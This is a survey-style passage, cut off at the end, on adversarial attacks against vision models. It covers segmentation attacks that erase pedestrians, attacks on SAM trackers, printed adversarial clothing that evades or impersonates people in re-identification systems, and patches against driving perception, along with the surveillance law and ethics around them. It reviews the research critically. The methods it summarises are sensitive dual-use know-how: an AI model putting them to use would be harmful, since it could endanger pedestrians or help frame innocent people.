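On PASCAL VOC, the attack cut the mIoU of FCN-VGG, an early segmentation network, from 65.5 to 4.1. Xie and colleagues did not attack background pixels, and background is one of the 21 classes. An IoU of 86 for background and zero for every other class would also give an mIoU of 4.1, so the network may not have labeled any object pixels correctly. Shuffling the rows and columns of the perturbation brought the mIoU back to 65.47, which shows that the attack depends on the perturbation's spatial pattern.

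The original algorithm was supposed to continue until every pixel was misclassified. According to *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022), which introduced ALMAProx, this rarely happens on Cityscapes even after hundreds of steps, and the released code stops once 99% of pixels are misclassified.

### One pattern for every image

Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, looked for a single perturbation that imposes a chosen scene on images the attacker has never seen. They averaged the gradient of the loss above over a set of training images and took PGD steps along the average. They left a pixel out of the loss once the model predicted that pixel's target class with a probability above 0.75, much as masked cross-entropy ignores pixels that have already flipped.

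The attacks used two kinds of target. The first was a fixed scene, the segmentation map of one street in Mönchengladbach, which the model was to output for every image. Against a fixed security camera, an attacker could use a map of the empty shop to hide a burglary. The second kind removed all pedestrians and kept the rest of each map, which an attacker might want to do to an emergency braking system. The table gives the results for FCN-8s on unseen Cityscapes images, as percentages of pixels.

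| Largest change, in brightness levels | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scene: pixels matching the target | 60.9 | 80.3 | 91.0 | 96.3 |
| Erasure: pedestrian pixels hidden | 34 | 81 | 92 | 93 |
| Erasure: other pixels kept | 94 | 85 | 86 | 87 |

The fixed scene is the more surprising result because a person can still clearly see the real street. The noise contains faint edges in the shape of the target scene, and the network predicts much the same scene from the noise alone.

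How well the attack erases pedestrians depends heavily on $\omega$. With equal weights, the attack hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels and kept 96% of the others. The results in the table use $\omega = 0.9999$, which makes each pedestrian pixel count 9,999 times as much as any other pixel. If pedestrians fill 1% of a frame, their pixels have about 100 times the total weight of all other pixels.

The pattern that hides pedestrians also changes how the model labels the background. At a budget of 10 levels, 14% of the other pixels get a different label, or about 70,000 in a 1024 × 512 image. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that the patchy result would probably look suspicious on closer inspection. Perturbations computed separately for each image hid the pedestrians and kept the background almost perfectly, so the errors come from making one pattern fit all images.

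### Erasing a car by altering a wall

These attacks may alter the object they hide. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, tested whether an attacker can hide an object by altering only its surroundings. They used two non-overlapping masks, one for the pixels the attacker may perturb and one for the pixels whose labels should change.

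A perturbation in one part of an image can change labels elsewhere because a segmentation network labels each pixel using a wider area, its receptive field. For example, a small grey region could be road or wall, and its surroundings help the network tell which. The networks compared gather this context in different ways, and a perturbation can spread through any of them. FCN, the oldest design, relies mostly on nearby features. DRN spaces out the inputs to its filters so that each filter covers a wider area. PSPNet averages features over regions of several sizes. PSANet and DANet use attention, which lets every position draw directly on every other.

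In the main test, Nakka and Salzmann perturbed only pixels in static classes, such as road and building, and tried to make the model label vehicles and people as the nearest background class. They then also excluded pixels within a certain distance of any moving object from the perturbation. The table shows the share of targeted pixels that received the intended false label under an ℓ∞ attack on 1024 × 512-pixel Cityscapes images.

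| Network | Clean mIoU | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 66 | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 64 | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 67 | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 73 | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 72 | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

The attack stopped at 90% success, so the test capped the three scores of 90%. PSANet was the most vulnerable at long range. A network's reach explains the results better than its accuracy does, although Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to these attacks. DRN and DANet score about the same as FCN on clean images but are much easier to attack. The test used only images in which vehicles cover at least 8% of the frame, which favours the attacker.

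At a distance of 100 pixels, the attacker could still alter a large area. To find the most important places, Nakka and Salzmann divided the static regions into blocks of 120 × 60 pixels and added the penalty $\lambda \sum_b \lVert \delta_b \rVert_2$ to the loss, where $\delta_b$ is the part of the perturbation in block $b$. Because the norms are not squared, the penalty pushes whole blocks to zero instead of shrinking all of them. The attack then kept only the blocks with the strongest perturbations. By altering 5% of the static area, it changed 44% of the targeted pixels for PSANet and 21% for PSPNet and DANet, but only 1% for FCN.

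They also trained a single patch to be placed at the centre of every image, without targeting a particular false scene. A patch covering 2.3% of the image changed 60% of PSANet's labels, 11% of PSPNet's and 4% of FCN's. The effect was mostly confined to the patch's own area in FCN, but spread further in PSANet and PSPNet, which use more context. Brown and colleagues had expected a patch to affect only its own area in a segmentation model. These patches were digital; the discussion of automated driving covers printed ones.

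### Plausible scenes and ruined ones

A defender can look for inconsistent labels by running the model on 50 random overlapping crops of an image and comparing the labels where the crops overlap. This usually exposes a perturbation of the whole image, because the false labels change when the model processes only part of the pattern. Nakka and Salzmann measured the check by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, with 0.5 being chance. The AUROC was 0.89 to 1.00 when the attack altered the whole image to falsify the whole map, but only 0.50 to 0.61 when it altered just the static regions to hide moving objects. Most of the map is still correct in the second case, so the crops mostly agree.

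Their own detector compares the network's internal features with those typical of each class, and it scored 0.87 to 1.00 on the same local attacks. None of the attacks in this comparison was designed to fool the detector as well as the segmentation model, so the detector may do worse against an attacker who knows about it.

In *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021) trained a generator to erase, insert or move people while keeping the false scene believable. It could change pixels by at most 10 brightness levels. To erase a person, the generator aims to give each of their pixels the class the model considered second most likely, so someone standing in front of a parked car tends to become part of the car. On Cityscapes, the attack changed the labels of 75% of the targeted pixels when erasing people, 91% when inserting them and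 68% when moving them, and preserved the labels of 89% to 93% of the other pixels. Inserting people may be easier because the generator doesn't have to fit them into the scene. A much larger generator, about twice the size of the network under attack, raised the success rate for erasure to 96%.

Even a believable false scene can contain objects that don't belong together, such as a boat on a motorway, and software can detect this. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) cites work by Cai and colleagues on attacks that keep the objects consistent with each other and can therefore fool defences that check for this.

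A plausible local error in a segmentation map is more dangerous than a ruined map when the system has a safeguard against obvious failure, the falsified object matters to the next decision, and no independent sensor would reveal the error. A ruined map is easy to notice. If half the road turns into sky, a car can slow down or fall back on another sensor, and a guard will check a camera whose output makes no sense. If only one pedestrian is missing, neither would have a reason to react. But if nothing checks the map, a ruined one is at least as bad as a local error, since every decision based on it may be wrong.

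Ordinary scores can also obscure such errors because they give more weight to large objects. Halmosi and colleagues found that small objects are also often easier to attack, even when a model resists attacks on large ones.

### What carries over to another model

Without the model's weights, an attacker can often ruin a segmentation map but has much less control over what replaces it. When Metzen and colleagues applied a fixed-scene perturbation made for FCN-8s to PSPNet, the IoU with the true labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the IoU with the intended scene, a street in Mönchengladbach, was only 9.5%.

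Dense adversary generation transferred even less well. Perturbations made for FCN-VGG lowered mIoU from 67.1 to 16.4 on the same architecture trained on different images, and from 70.7 to 45.2 on a DeepLab model with the same VGG backbone (the part of the network that extracts features). On a DeepLab model with a ResNet-101 backbone, mIoU only fell from 76.1 to 74.0. One reason may be that the attack stops targeting a pixel once its label flips. The perturbations changed colour values by only about 0.4 brightness levels (root mean square), which leaves little margin for a different network.

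In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) blame poor transfer on two problems. First, the target model can use intact context to correct the label of a perturbed object, such as using a rider to recognise a motorcycle. Second, the perturbation relies too much on features specific to the surrogate model. Context spreads the damage in the indirect attacks, but those attackers had the target model's weights and could make the context misleading. A perturbation built on another model may leave much of the context usable.

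SegTrans therefore hides most of the image while it computes the perturbation. It divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a random square of 32 × 32 pixels in each and blacks out the rest. Each attack step uses five such versions and sums their cross-entropy losses. The perturbation has to cause errors when only scattered fragments are visible, so it depends less on any one arrangement of the scene.

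The table shows the mIoU of DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone after attacks made using an FCN with a ResNet-50 backbone as the surrogate, at a budget of 8/255. Song and colleagues report the drop in mIoU as the "attack success rate", so the scores here are the clean mIoU minus that drop. The last column is a root mean square calculated from their image-quality scores for PASCAL VOC.

| Attack | PASCAL VOC | Cityscapes | Typical change, in brightness levels |
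|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 64.1 | – |
| PGD | 37.7 | 19.8 | 3.3 |
| SegPGD | 34.3 | 18.2 | 3.3 |
| CosPGD | 36.5 | 16.5 | 3.3 |
| EBAD (several surrogates) | 25.7 | 10.3 | 3.3 |
| FGSM with many steps and momentum | 24.5 | 13.6 | 6.2 |
| SegTrans | 13.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

SegTrans does the most damage, but some of its lead probably comes from making larger changes, since it uses nearly all of its budget while PGD uses less than half. The momentum attack is a fairer comparison because its changes are almost as large as those of SegTrans, which still leads it by about 10 points on both datasets.

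The surrogate's backbone matters a great deal in Song and colleagues' results, although they write that the choice of surrogate has little effect. On PASCAL VOC, the attack leaves the same target with an mIoU of 40.6 if the FCN surrogate uses a small MobileNet backbone, and 2.1 if it uses ResNet-101, which is also the target's backbone. Xie and colleagues found the same dependence eight years earlier. Many segmentation models are built on a few public backbones, so guessing the right one may not be hard.

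SegTrans is not designed to impose a chosen scene. The best evidence for targeted transfer comes from Chen and colleagues, who swapped attacks between two DeepLabV3+ models with different backbones. An erasure attack trained against the MobileNet version had a success rate of 89.2% on the ResNet-101 version, compared with 89.9% for an attack trained directly on the ResNet-101 version. But they call this an "overall" rate without explaining how it combines changed and preserved pixels. If it counts all pixels together, the unchanged background could account for most of it.

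### Segment Anything

The models discussed so far choose from a fixed list of classes. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) instead outlines whatever object the user indicates with a point or a box. SAM 2 also follows the object through a video by storing features from earlier frames in a memory. SAM 3 also accepts a short phrase, such as "red coat", and finds everything that matches it. The simplest false scene an attacker can make these models see is one where the requested object is missing.

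*Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) describes the early attacks on SAM. Attack-SAM used PGD to change the mask for a particular image and prompt. UAD attacked the image encoder's features, which don't depend on the prompt, and DarkSAM used a single perturbation that works on many images. These methods don't carry over directly to SAM 2, partly because of its memory.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked SAM 3 in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, using one perturbation of size 10/255 for all videos, frames and prompts. SAM 3's detector first estimates the probability that the requested object is present. The attack tries several points, boxes and phrasings for each object, picks those the detector responds to most strongly, and pushes the estimated probability towards 1%. It also disrupts how SAM 3's memory changes from frame to frame. The attacker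 needs SAM 3's weights, which are public.

With text prompts, mIoU on video fell from 68.5 to 0.0. With point prompts, it fell from 69–85 to 6–8 on three datasets. It stayed highest with box prompts, at 25–41, perhaps because a box already gives the model the object's location. The comparison isn't quite even, because the text test used the dataset on which Zhou and colleagues had trained the perturbation, while the point and box tests used others.

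Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026), in *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, tried to make SAM 2 follow the wrong object instead of losing the right one. Their white-box attack, DistractAttack, collects likely decoys from three sources: regions with features similar to the target's, alternative masks that the model generated but did not select, and areas outside the target that receive high attention from the model. It then optimises a loss that weakens the mask over the target, strengthens it over the decoys that recur most consistently, and moves the target's features towards those of the decoys.

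One version of the attack on SAM 2.1-Large adds the same perturbation, of size 8/255, to every frame of a video. Another adds a perturbation of size 4/255 to only the first frame, in which the user marks the object. Tracking quality fell from 0.836 on clean video to 0.420 with every frame altered and to 0.076 with only the first altered. Altering only the first frame does more harm because the model stores a corrupted description of the object and keeps using it on clean frames.

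The attack only partly achieves its aim of making the model segment a plausible wrong object, because the model more often reports the target object as absent. When every frame was altered, the rate of drifting to something else rose from 0.7% to 10.8%, compared with 2.5% for the best earlier attack, and the rate of wrongly reporting the object as absent rose from 0.4% to 15.8%. When only the first frame was altered, the model drifted in 9.3% of cases and wrongly reported the object as absent in 65.7%.

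Perturbations also transferred among five trackers based on SAM 2, including some designed to resist distractors. When the attack altered only the first frame, the other trackers scored between 0.08 and 0.19 on tracking quality. But all five use SAM 2.1-Large, so this is much weaker evidence of transfer than success against an independently trained model would be.

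## Can a person defeat re-identification in the street, and what does that mean for surveillance?

A pedestrian can't edit the query or gallery images, but they can choose what to wear. In two small experiments, one with five wearers and the other with three, printed clothing made re-ID networks miss most of the people who wore it. Neither experiment involved a deployed surveillance system.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

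A perturbation of eight brightness levels would be lost in printing, so a worn pattern has to be visible. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) describes other obstacles. Distance, angle and light vary, as in any physical attack. Printers also lose fine detail, cloth distorts as the wearer moves, and other people may block the view. Several cameras with different angles and resolutions may record the same walk, and some systems also check a person's face or gait.

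The re-ID network also gets only a small crop from the person detector. If someone 1.7 metres tall fills the height of a 128 × 64 pixel crop, a print 40 centimetres wide is only about 30 pixels wide. The detector's box shifts from frame to frame, so the print's position in the crop changes too. Attackers can prepare for many of these changes with expectation over transformation.

Re-ID is in one respect harder to fool than an image classifier, because a bold print appears in every picture of the wearer and normally makes those pictures easier to match.

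### A pattern that looks different to each camera

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *advPattern*, therefore looked for a pattern that changes a person's embedding in a different way at each camera. At every step they took two pictures of the wearer from one camera, $x^o$ and $x^+$, and one from another camera, $x^-$. They inserted the pattern $\delta$ into all three and minimised

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[s(x^o, x^-) - \beta\, s(x^o, x^+)\bigr] + \kappa\, TV(\delta),$$

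where $s$ is the similarity that the re-ID model computes for two images, and $\beta$ and $\kappa$ are weights. The total variation $TV$ is high when neighbouring pixels differ abruptly, so the last term favours smooth patterns.

The first term pushes features from different cameras apart, and the second pulls features from the same camera together. Although a search usually counts only matches from other cameras, the second term is included to keep the pattern working as the wearer moves around within one camera's view. For impersonation, the objective also rewards similarity to pictures of a chosen person.

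Wang and colleagues recorded 30 people with three cameras on campus streets. Without a pattern, the first of their two networks had a rank-1 accuracy of 87.9% on these people. Adding the patterns digitally to pictures that the optimisation had not used cut this to 4.2%.

In the physical test, five of the 30 people wore printed patterns and stood at 14 points roughly 4 to 10 metres from a camera. Rank-1 accuracy averaged 27.1% in the evasion test. In the impersonation test, which used the second network, the person being impersonated ranked first in 47.1% of searches.

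The drop from 87.9% to 27.1% compares different groups, because the first figure covers all 30 people. The drops reported for the 14 points imply that the five wearers had a rank-1 accuracy of 100% at those points without the pattern. The results for the individual points average 25.7%, slightly less than the published 27.1%.

These results rest on few observations. Wang and colleagues ran 100 queries per point, but every rank-1 score is a multiple of 20%, as if each of the five wearers either passed or failed outright at each point. Rank-1 under evasion was 0% at four points and 80% at the worst one. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to distance and steep angles, but the pattern worked well at the widest angle, and rank-1 at the farthest point was only 40%. A wearer would find it hard to predict where the pattern fails.

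Printing also made the attack much weaker. The digital patterns lowered the average similarity between pictures of the same person by 0.40, and the printed ones by only 0.14. Even the smaller drop was enough to rank strangers above the wearer in most searches.

The attacker in this experiment had the model's weights and pictures of themselves from each camera's position, so the results don't show what would happen at an unfamiliar camera. The physical test also had no control in which people wore an ordinary bold print of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the optimisation.

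### Clothing against infrared matching

Su and colleagues tested clothing against a system that matches colour and infrared pictures. They designed the clothing without using the target network. These systems may rely heavily on edges, because a person's outlines remain visible in both types of picture. The researchers trained one network to describe a person's edges and another to generate camouflage-like patterns that disrupt the description.

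Three people wore the resulting clothes indoors and outdoors, and the gallery contained 20 people. In ordinary clothes, the wearers ranked first in 70% to 85% of searches. In the printed clothes, they never ranked first and were in the top five in only 5% to 15% of searches. A random ranking would put a wearer in the top five about 25% of the time, so the clothes seem to have made the two types of picture less alike as well as hiding useful features.

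Each figure comes from 20 tests, and this experiment also had no ordinary patterned clothing as a control. But the small gallery probably didn't make evasion look easier than it is, because a larger one would contain more strangers who could rank above the wearer.

### One generator for every target

Wang and colleagues ran a separate optimisation for each wearer and target. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026) trained a network that produces a patch for a new pair of people in a single pass. Its encoder extracts features from a picture of the attacker and one of the target, and its decoder turns them into a patch. The impersonation loss has two terms, one that pulls the altered picture's embedding towards the target and one that pushes it away from the attacker. The evasion loss uses only the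 second term.

Despite the paper's title, the evasion tests used whole-body pictures. On Market-1501, the patch cut mAP from 90% to 0.4% on the network it was trained against, while a random patch cut it to 75%. On a ResNet-50 it had not been trained against, the patch cut mAP from 72% to 0.4%.

But the patch has to be large and conspicuous. A patch about a third of the size left mAP at 60%. A more natural-looking version reduced mAP to 5% on the original network but only to 43% on the ResNet-50, where the top match was still correct for 87% of queries.

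The impersonation tests used faces, and an attempt succeeded if the similarity to the target exceeded a threshold. The success rate was 54% with a ResNet-50 and 27% with FaceNet, a face recognition model. Neither figure measures how often a whole-body search would return the target first.

| Study | Tested on people in front of cameras | Tested only in digital images | Attacker's access to the target model |
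|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Evasion and impersonation, five wearers | Attacks on the full group of 30 people | Weights |
| Su and colleagues | Evasion, three wearers | Evasion on two public datasets | None needed |
| Claudel and colleagues | Nothing | Evasion on bodies, impersonation on faces | Weights in some tests, none in others |

Claudel and colleagues leave physical tests to future work. Their method pastes the patch onto the query, but someone who wore it all day would have it in the gallery pictures too. In their face tests, the patch drew nearly all the network's attention. If the same happened with bodies, two pictures with the same patch might match each other very well, which is the problem advPattern's objective is meant to solve.

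### From the camera to the operator

A person who fools the re-ID network may still not escape the surveillance system. The system detects people, tracks each of them through one camera's footage, compares them across cameras, and then shows the results to a human operator. None of the three studies tested a wearer against this whole process.

Evading the detector would hide a person most completely, because the system would have no cropped image of them to search. Researchers have also worked more actively on such clothing in recent years. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that a camouflage pattern had an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors, and also describes tests of printed clothes at various distances and angles. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) found that one set of clothes could defeat several detector defences.

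Adding a thermal camera won't necessarily stop a person from evading detection. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes that evaded detectors combining ordinary and thermal images, at distances of 2 to 15 metres and from all sides.

But a detector runs on every frame, so it has many chances to find a person. If clothing hides the woman in the red coat in 86% of frames, and a camera films her for ten seconds at 25 frames per second, the detector still finds her in about 35 frames. One clear crop may be enough for a search. This is why Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) optimised their clothing over entire walking videos in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*.

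The tracker can correct some detection errors by connecting the woman's position before a gap with her position after it. But if she crosses paths with someone else and the tracker swaps them, her track will contain pictures of both people, and the re-ID network will base its comparison on that mixture.

At the re-ID stage, an operator can search again with a different picture, so an evader has to succeed repeatedly. If each search has a 27% chance of returning a correct match in first place, five independent searches have a 79% chance of doing so at least once. Real searches for the same person aren't independent, so the true figure may be lower.

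The operator can correct a false match more easily than a missed one. A false match comes with a picture, a time and a place that the operator can check. A missed match gives the operator no result to check, so they would have to watch the original footage to notice the error.

Police don't always make such checks, at least with faces. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) cites a Washington Post investigation that found many departments arrested people solely because of a facial recognition match, even where their own rules forbade it. In one case, according to Fortune, officers ignored DNA evidence and fingerprints that pointed to someone else. A whole-body match is usually weaker evidence than a facial match, which might make officers more careful. But it also gives them less detail for ruling out a lookalike.

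### Searching for people without their faces

US police already have commercial tools for finding people by their bodies and clothes. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) describes Track, made by the video analytics company Veritone. Users can search for people by body size, gender, hairstyle, clothes, shoes or accessories, and Track can assemble a timeline of one person's movements across different video feeds. It had 400 customers in May 2025, including police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors began using it in August 2024.

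Track worked only on recorded video at the time, but Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, expected a version for live video within a year. He said the idea was to help identify suspects where the law doesn't allow police to track faces. The head of the company's public-sector business called Track a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of long recordings. If police use it that way, they may never watch the footage it leaves out, so they could fail to find a person the software misses.

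The attacks above may work poorly against this kind of search. They alter distances between embeddings, but a Track user can specify attributes directly. A jacket with a strange colourful print could distort an embedding and still be easy to describe. None of the three re-ID studies tested Track, and its published description doesn't specify what kind of network it uses.

Many US laws on facial recognition don't clearly cover such tools. San Francisco and Oakland ban almost all use of facial recognition, and Maine and Montana restrict police use. MIT Technology Review reports that these laws often refer to "biometric data", a vague term that generally covers faces, gait and fingerprints but not clothes. The magazine could not find out whether police were using Track in places that ban facial recognition. The Marshall Project (2025), a criminal justice news organisation, also lists Track as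 one way police departments can avoid facial recognition rules.

### How the EU AI Act treats re-ID

Remote biometric identification means using biometric data to identify people from a distance. The EU AI Act bans police from doing this in real time in public places, with a few exceptions. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists the exceptions as targeted searches for victims, preventing imminent threats and locating people suspected of certain crimes. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Dallmeier's *New EU guidelines on prohibited AI practices under the EU AI Act*.

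Most other remote biometric identification, including searches of recorded footage, counts as high-risk. High-risk systems are legal but must meet additional requirements. Article 15 requires them to be resilient against manipulation and explicitly mentions adversarial examples.

These requirements don't apply yet. Amendments postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric ones.

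Whether re-ID falls under either set of rules depends on whether it uses biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a person's gait as biometric, but not a red scarf or a blue jacket. According to the Commission's *Biometrics* page, police who track a fleeing suspect across cameras by clothing colour and body outline, without extracting biometric features, are not using a high-risk biometric system.

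By that standard, a search for the woman's red coat would fall outside the biometric rules. A re-ID network is a less clear case, because training rewards it for using anything that separates one person from another, which can include body shape and hair as well as clothes. The Act defines biometric data as the result of technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and a whole-body embedding could well meet that definition. The Commission's examples don't show how to classify one.

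A useful test would be to check whether a network still matches people after they change all their clothes. If it does, it must be using something about the person, and it's hard to see why that would not count as biometric. Whether it does matters for security as well as privacy, because Article 15 does not require systems outside the high-risk category to resist adversarial clothing.

### Suspects, innocent people and privacy

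Su and colleagues warn that a weakness in re-ID can let a criminal escape. This matters because the same searches can help find violent offenders and missing people. But advPattern is a demanding way to escape, since it requires the neural network's weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that changing clothes between cameras would be simpler, but object that it could attract the attention of human supervisors. That objection is weak in their own scenario, because police search stored footage only after something has happened, and a suspect could change coats out of view.

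Impersonation is more worrying because the harm falls on someone who did nothing and doesn't know about the attack. The 47.1% success rate came from a test with full access to the network, so it probably overstates what an outsider could do. Even so, a false match could make an innocent person a suspect, and investigators may then focus on confirming the match.

Re-ID can produce false matches without any attacker, since a stranger may rank first whenever the right person isn't in the gallery. Requiring independent evidence before an arrest would protect people whether or not an attack caused the false match. Keeping the original search results would help too, because without them it's hard for a wrongly accused person to show that the case began with a manipulated match. Fortune reports that few police departments keep records of their facial recognition use.

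For people who have done nothing wrong, evasion can be a form of self-defence. Su and colleagues mention celebrities who want to hide their whereabouts, but the privacy argument applies to many more people. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told MIT Technology Review that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter has the same profile every day. He called tracking that profile across many videos "pretty equivalent to face recognition".

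His colleague Stanley (2025), in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, compares AI surveillance to police officers on every block constantly noting what people do and wear. Police can also search for people without suspecting them of a serious crime. Corvin (2026), in *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches*, reports that 1,200 logs from Flock, which supplies cameras to US police, show officers using loitering labels to retrieve footage of people in cars and on foot.

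An adversarial garment works the same way for a burglar as for a protester. It also protects the protester rather poorly because, like any attacker without access to the system, they cannot be sure it will work. Someone who trusts such clothing may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Limits on who may search footage, and for what reasons, would also protect people in ordinary clothes, but only if police follow those limits.

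Research on these attacks can also help the people who run the cameras. Bedfordshire Police supported the work by Claudel and colleagues, who call for stronger defences. Su and colleagues suggest using their patterns to train more robust models.

The research itself raises a privacy problem. Duke University withdrew the DukeMTMC footage in 2019 because the researchers had filmed people on campus and published the recordings in ways its ethics board had not approved. Copies remained in circulation, including the cropped images that make up DukeMTMC-reID. Several of the transfer attacks described earlier used surrogate models trained on these images, and Claudel and colleagues were still using the images in 2026.

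Researchers have a practical reason to keep using the Duke images, since a new method is easier to compare with older ones on the same data. But they could rerun the older methods on a newer dataset, collected with the consent of the people in it, and make the comparison there. The people filmed at Duke can't withdraw their pictures from the copies that laboratories already have.

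## Do attacks on segmentation endanger automated driving?

A patch endangers a car only if it changes the labels, the wrong labels last while the car moves, and the car does something dangerous because of them. Researchers have shown many times that patches can change labels, and have partly shown that the wrong labels last while the car moves. Nearly all the evidence that attacks can make a car drive dangerously comes from attacks on other parts of the driving software.

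The noise attacks from earlier sections matter less on the road than adversarial posters, which anyone can put up without access to the car's systems. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* that an attacker who can edit the camera's images is already inside those systems and has more effective ways to cause harm.

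### From test images to a poster in the street

The most thorough test of such patches comes from Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. They attacked ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, three networks fast enough for driving, and PSPNet, which is slower. They compared three kinds of patch:

- A **fixed patch** always sits at the centre of the image during optimisation.
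- A **robust patch** uses expectation over transformation, with random noise, small shifts and sizes from 80% to 120%.
- A **scene-specific patch** targets one billboard at a known place. The attacker uses the positions of the billboard and the camera to calculate exactly how the patch will look from each viewpoint.

Their loss leaves out the pixels under the patch and splits the rest into those the network still gets right and those it gets wrong. The attack follows

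$$\gamma\,\frac{\nabla L_{right}}{\lVert \nabla L_{right}\rVert_2} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\nabla L_{wrong}}{\lVert \nabla L_{wrong}\rVert_2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of pixels that are still right. The weights shift during the attack much as they do in SegPGD. For a robust patch on ICNet, this loss converged after about 25 passes through the training images, while plain cross-entropy was still slowly improving after 200.

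The table gives mIoU. The Cityscapes patches measured 200 × 400 pixels, about 4% of the frame. The other results are averages over three billboards in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where the patches were 7.5 metres wide and 3.75 metres high.

| Network | Cityscapes, no patch | Random patch | Fixed | Robust | CARLA, random patch | Fixed | Robust | Scene-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
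| ICNet | 78 | 67 | 45 | 50 | 59 | 59 | 56 | 56 |
| BiSeNet | 69 | 61 | 21 | 29 | 50 | 49 | 47 | 45 |
| DDRNet | 78 | 71 | 42 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 52 | 51 |
| PSPNet | 79 | 73 | 0 | 23 | – | – | – | – |

The fixed patch did the most damage on Cityscapes but almost none in the simulator, where the car's distance and angle to the billboard change. Even the scene-specific patch, on a billboard the size of a small house front, lowered mIoU by only about 6 points more than a random pattern did. The effect also varied by location, with BiSeNet losing 13 points at one billboard and 2 at each of the others.

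PSPNet, which the indirect local attacks described earlier also fooled, was by far the most vulnerable network on Cityscapes. In the faster networks, the errors mostly stayed near the patch.

For the road test, Nesti and colleagues collected images with a dashboard camera while driving through their city. They optimised a robust patch against ICNet on 1,000 of these images and printed it as a 1 × 2 metre poster. The poster changed the labels in a sizeable area around it but not in distant parts of the image. A random print of the same size did not have this effect. The test was small, partly because large rigid prints are expensive and quiet street corners are hard to find.

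Nesti and colleagues concluded that segmentation models are harder to fool with patches than classifiers or object detectors. They based this on other researchers' results and did not test the same patch on all three kinds of model. The measures of success also differ, since the toaster sticker only had to change one label, while a patch used against a segmentation model has to make it mislabel much of the street before mIoU drops far. The model can miss a pedestrian even when mIoU drops only slightly.

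### Does the error last as the car approaches?

Rossolini and colleagues, from the same laboratory, measured the poster's effect frame by frame. They made a copy of each frame with the poster painted white and counted how many pixels outside the poster were labelled differently in the two versions. In the early frames, under 15% of those pixels differed, and the effect grew as the car came closer. When an error appears late, the software has less time to react to the wrong labels, but also less time to correct them.

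They also tested whether a patch can produce a particular error. They placed two patches in each Cityscapes image and tried to make the model label road as pavement, or pedestrians as whatever was nearest to them. The table shows the IoU of the attacked class before and after the attack.

| Intended error | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road becomes pavement, patches made for one image | 96 → 81 | 96 → 7 | 97 → 0 |
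| Road becomes pavement, same patches for all images | 98 → 94 | 98 → 37 | 98 → 12 |
| Pedestrians disappear, patches made for one image | 48 → 19 | 56 → 30 | 65 → 26 |
| Pedestrians disappear, same patches for all images | 76 → 73 | 85 → 70 | 89 → 88 |

A printed patch can't change with every frame, so the rows for all images are closer to what a car would encounter. In those rows, the attack that might make a car stop works well on one network and fairly well on another, but the attack that might make it hit someone barely works.

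Part of the difficulty is that a small patch can't produce every possible label map. Kontár and Horváth (2022), in *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, changed the labels of 7,461 pixels with a patch of 2 × 2 pixels on a parked car's headlamp. But such a patch has only 12 colour values, with 256 levels each, so there are $2^{96}$ possible patches. With 19 classes, that is enough to choose the labels of at most 22 pixels freely. They make a more general version of this argument by counting the regions in which a network behaves linearly. They accept that this doesn't make patches harmless, since an attacker may need only one particular map.

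Strong patches also cause unusually high activations inside the network, and Rossolini and colleagues built a detector that looks for them and adds little computing time. When they optimised patches to avoid the detector, the patches that evaded it did little damage. The detector was less reliable on the poster, where it flagged the closest frames but missed an earlier one in which several areas already had wrong labels. Certified defences try to give a guarantee instead.

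### One patch, one model

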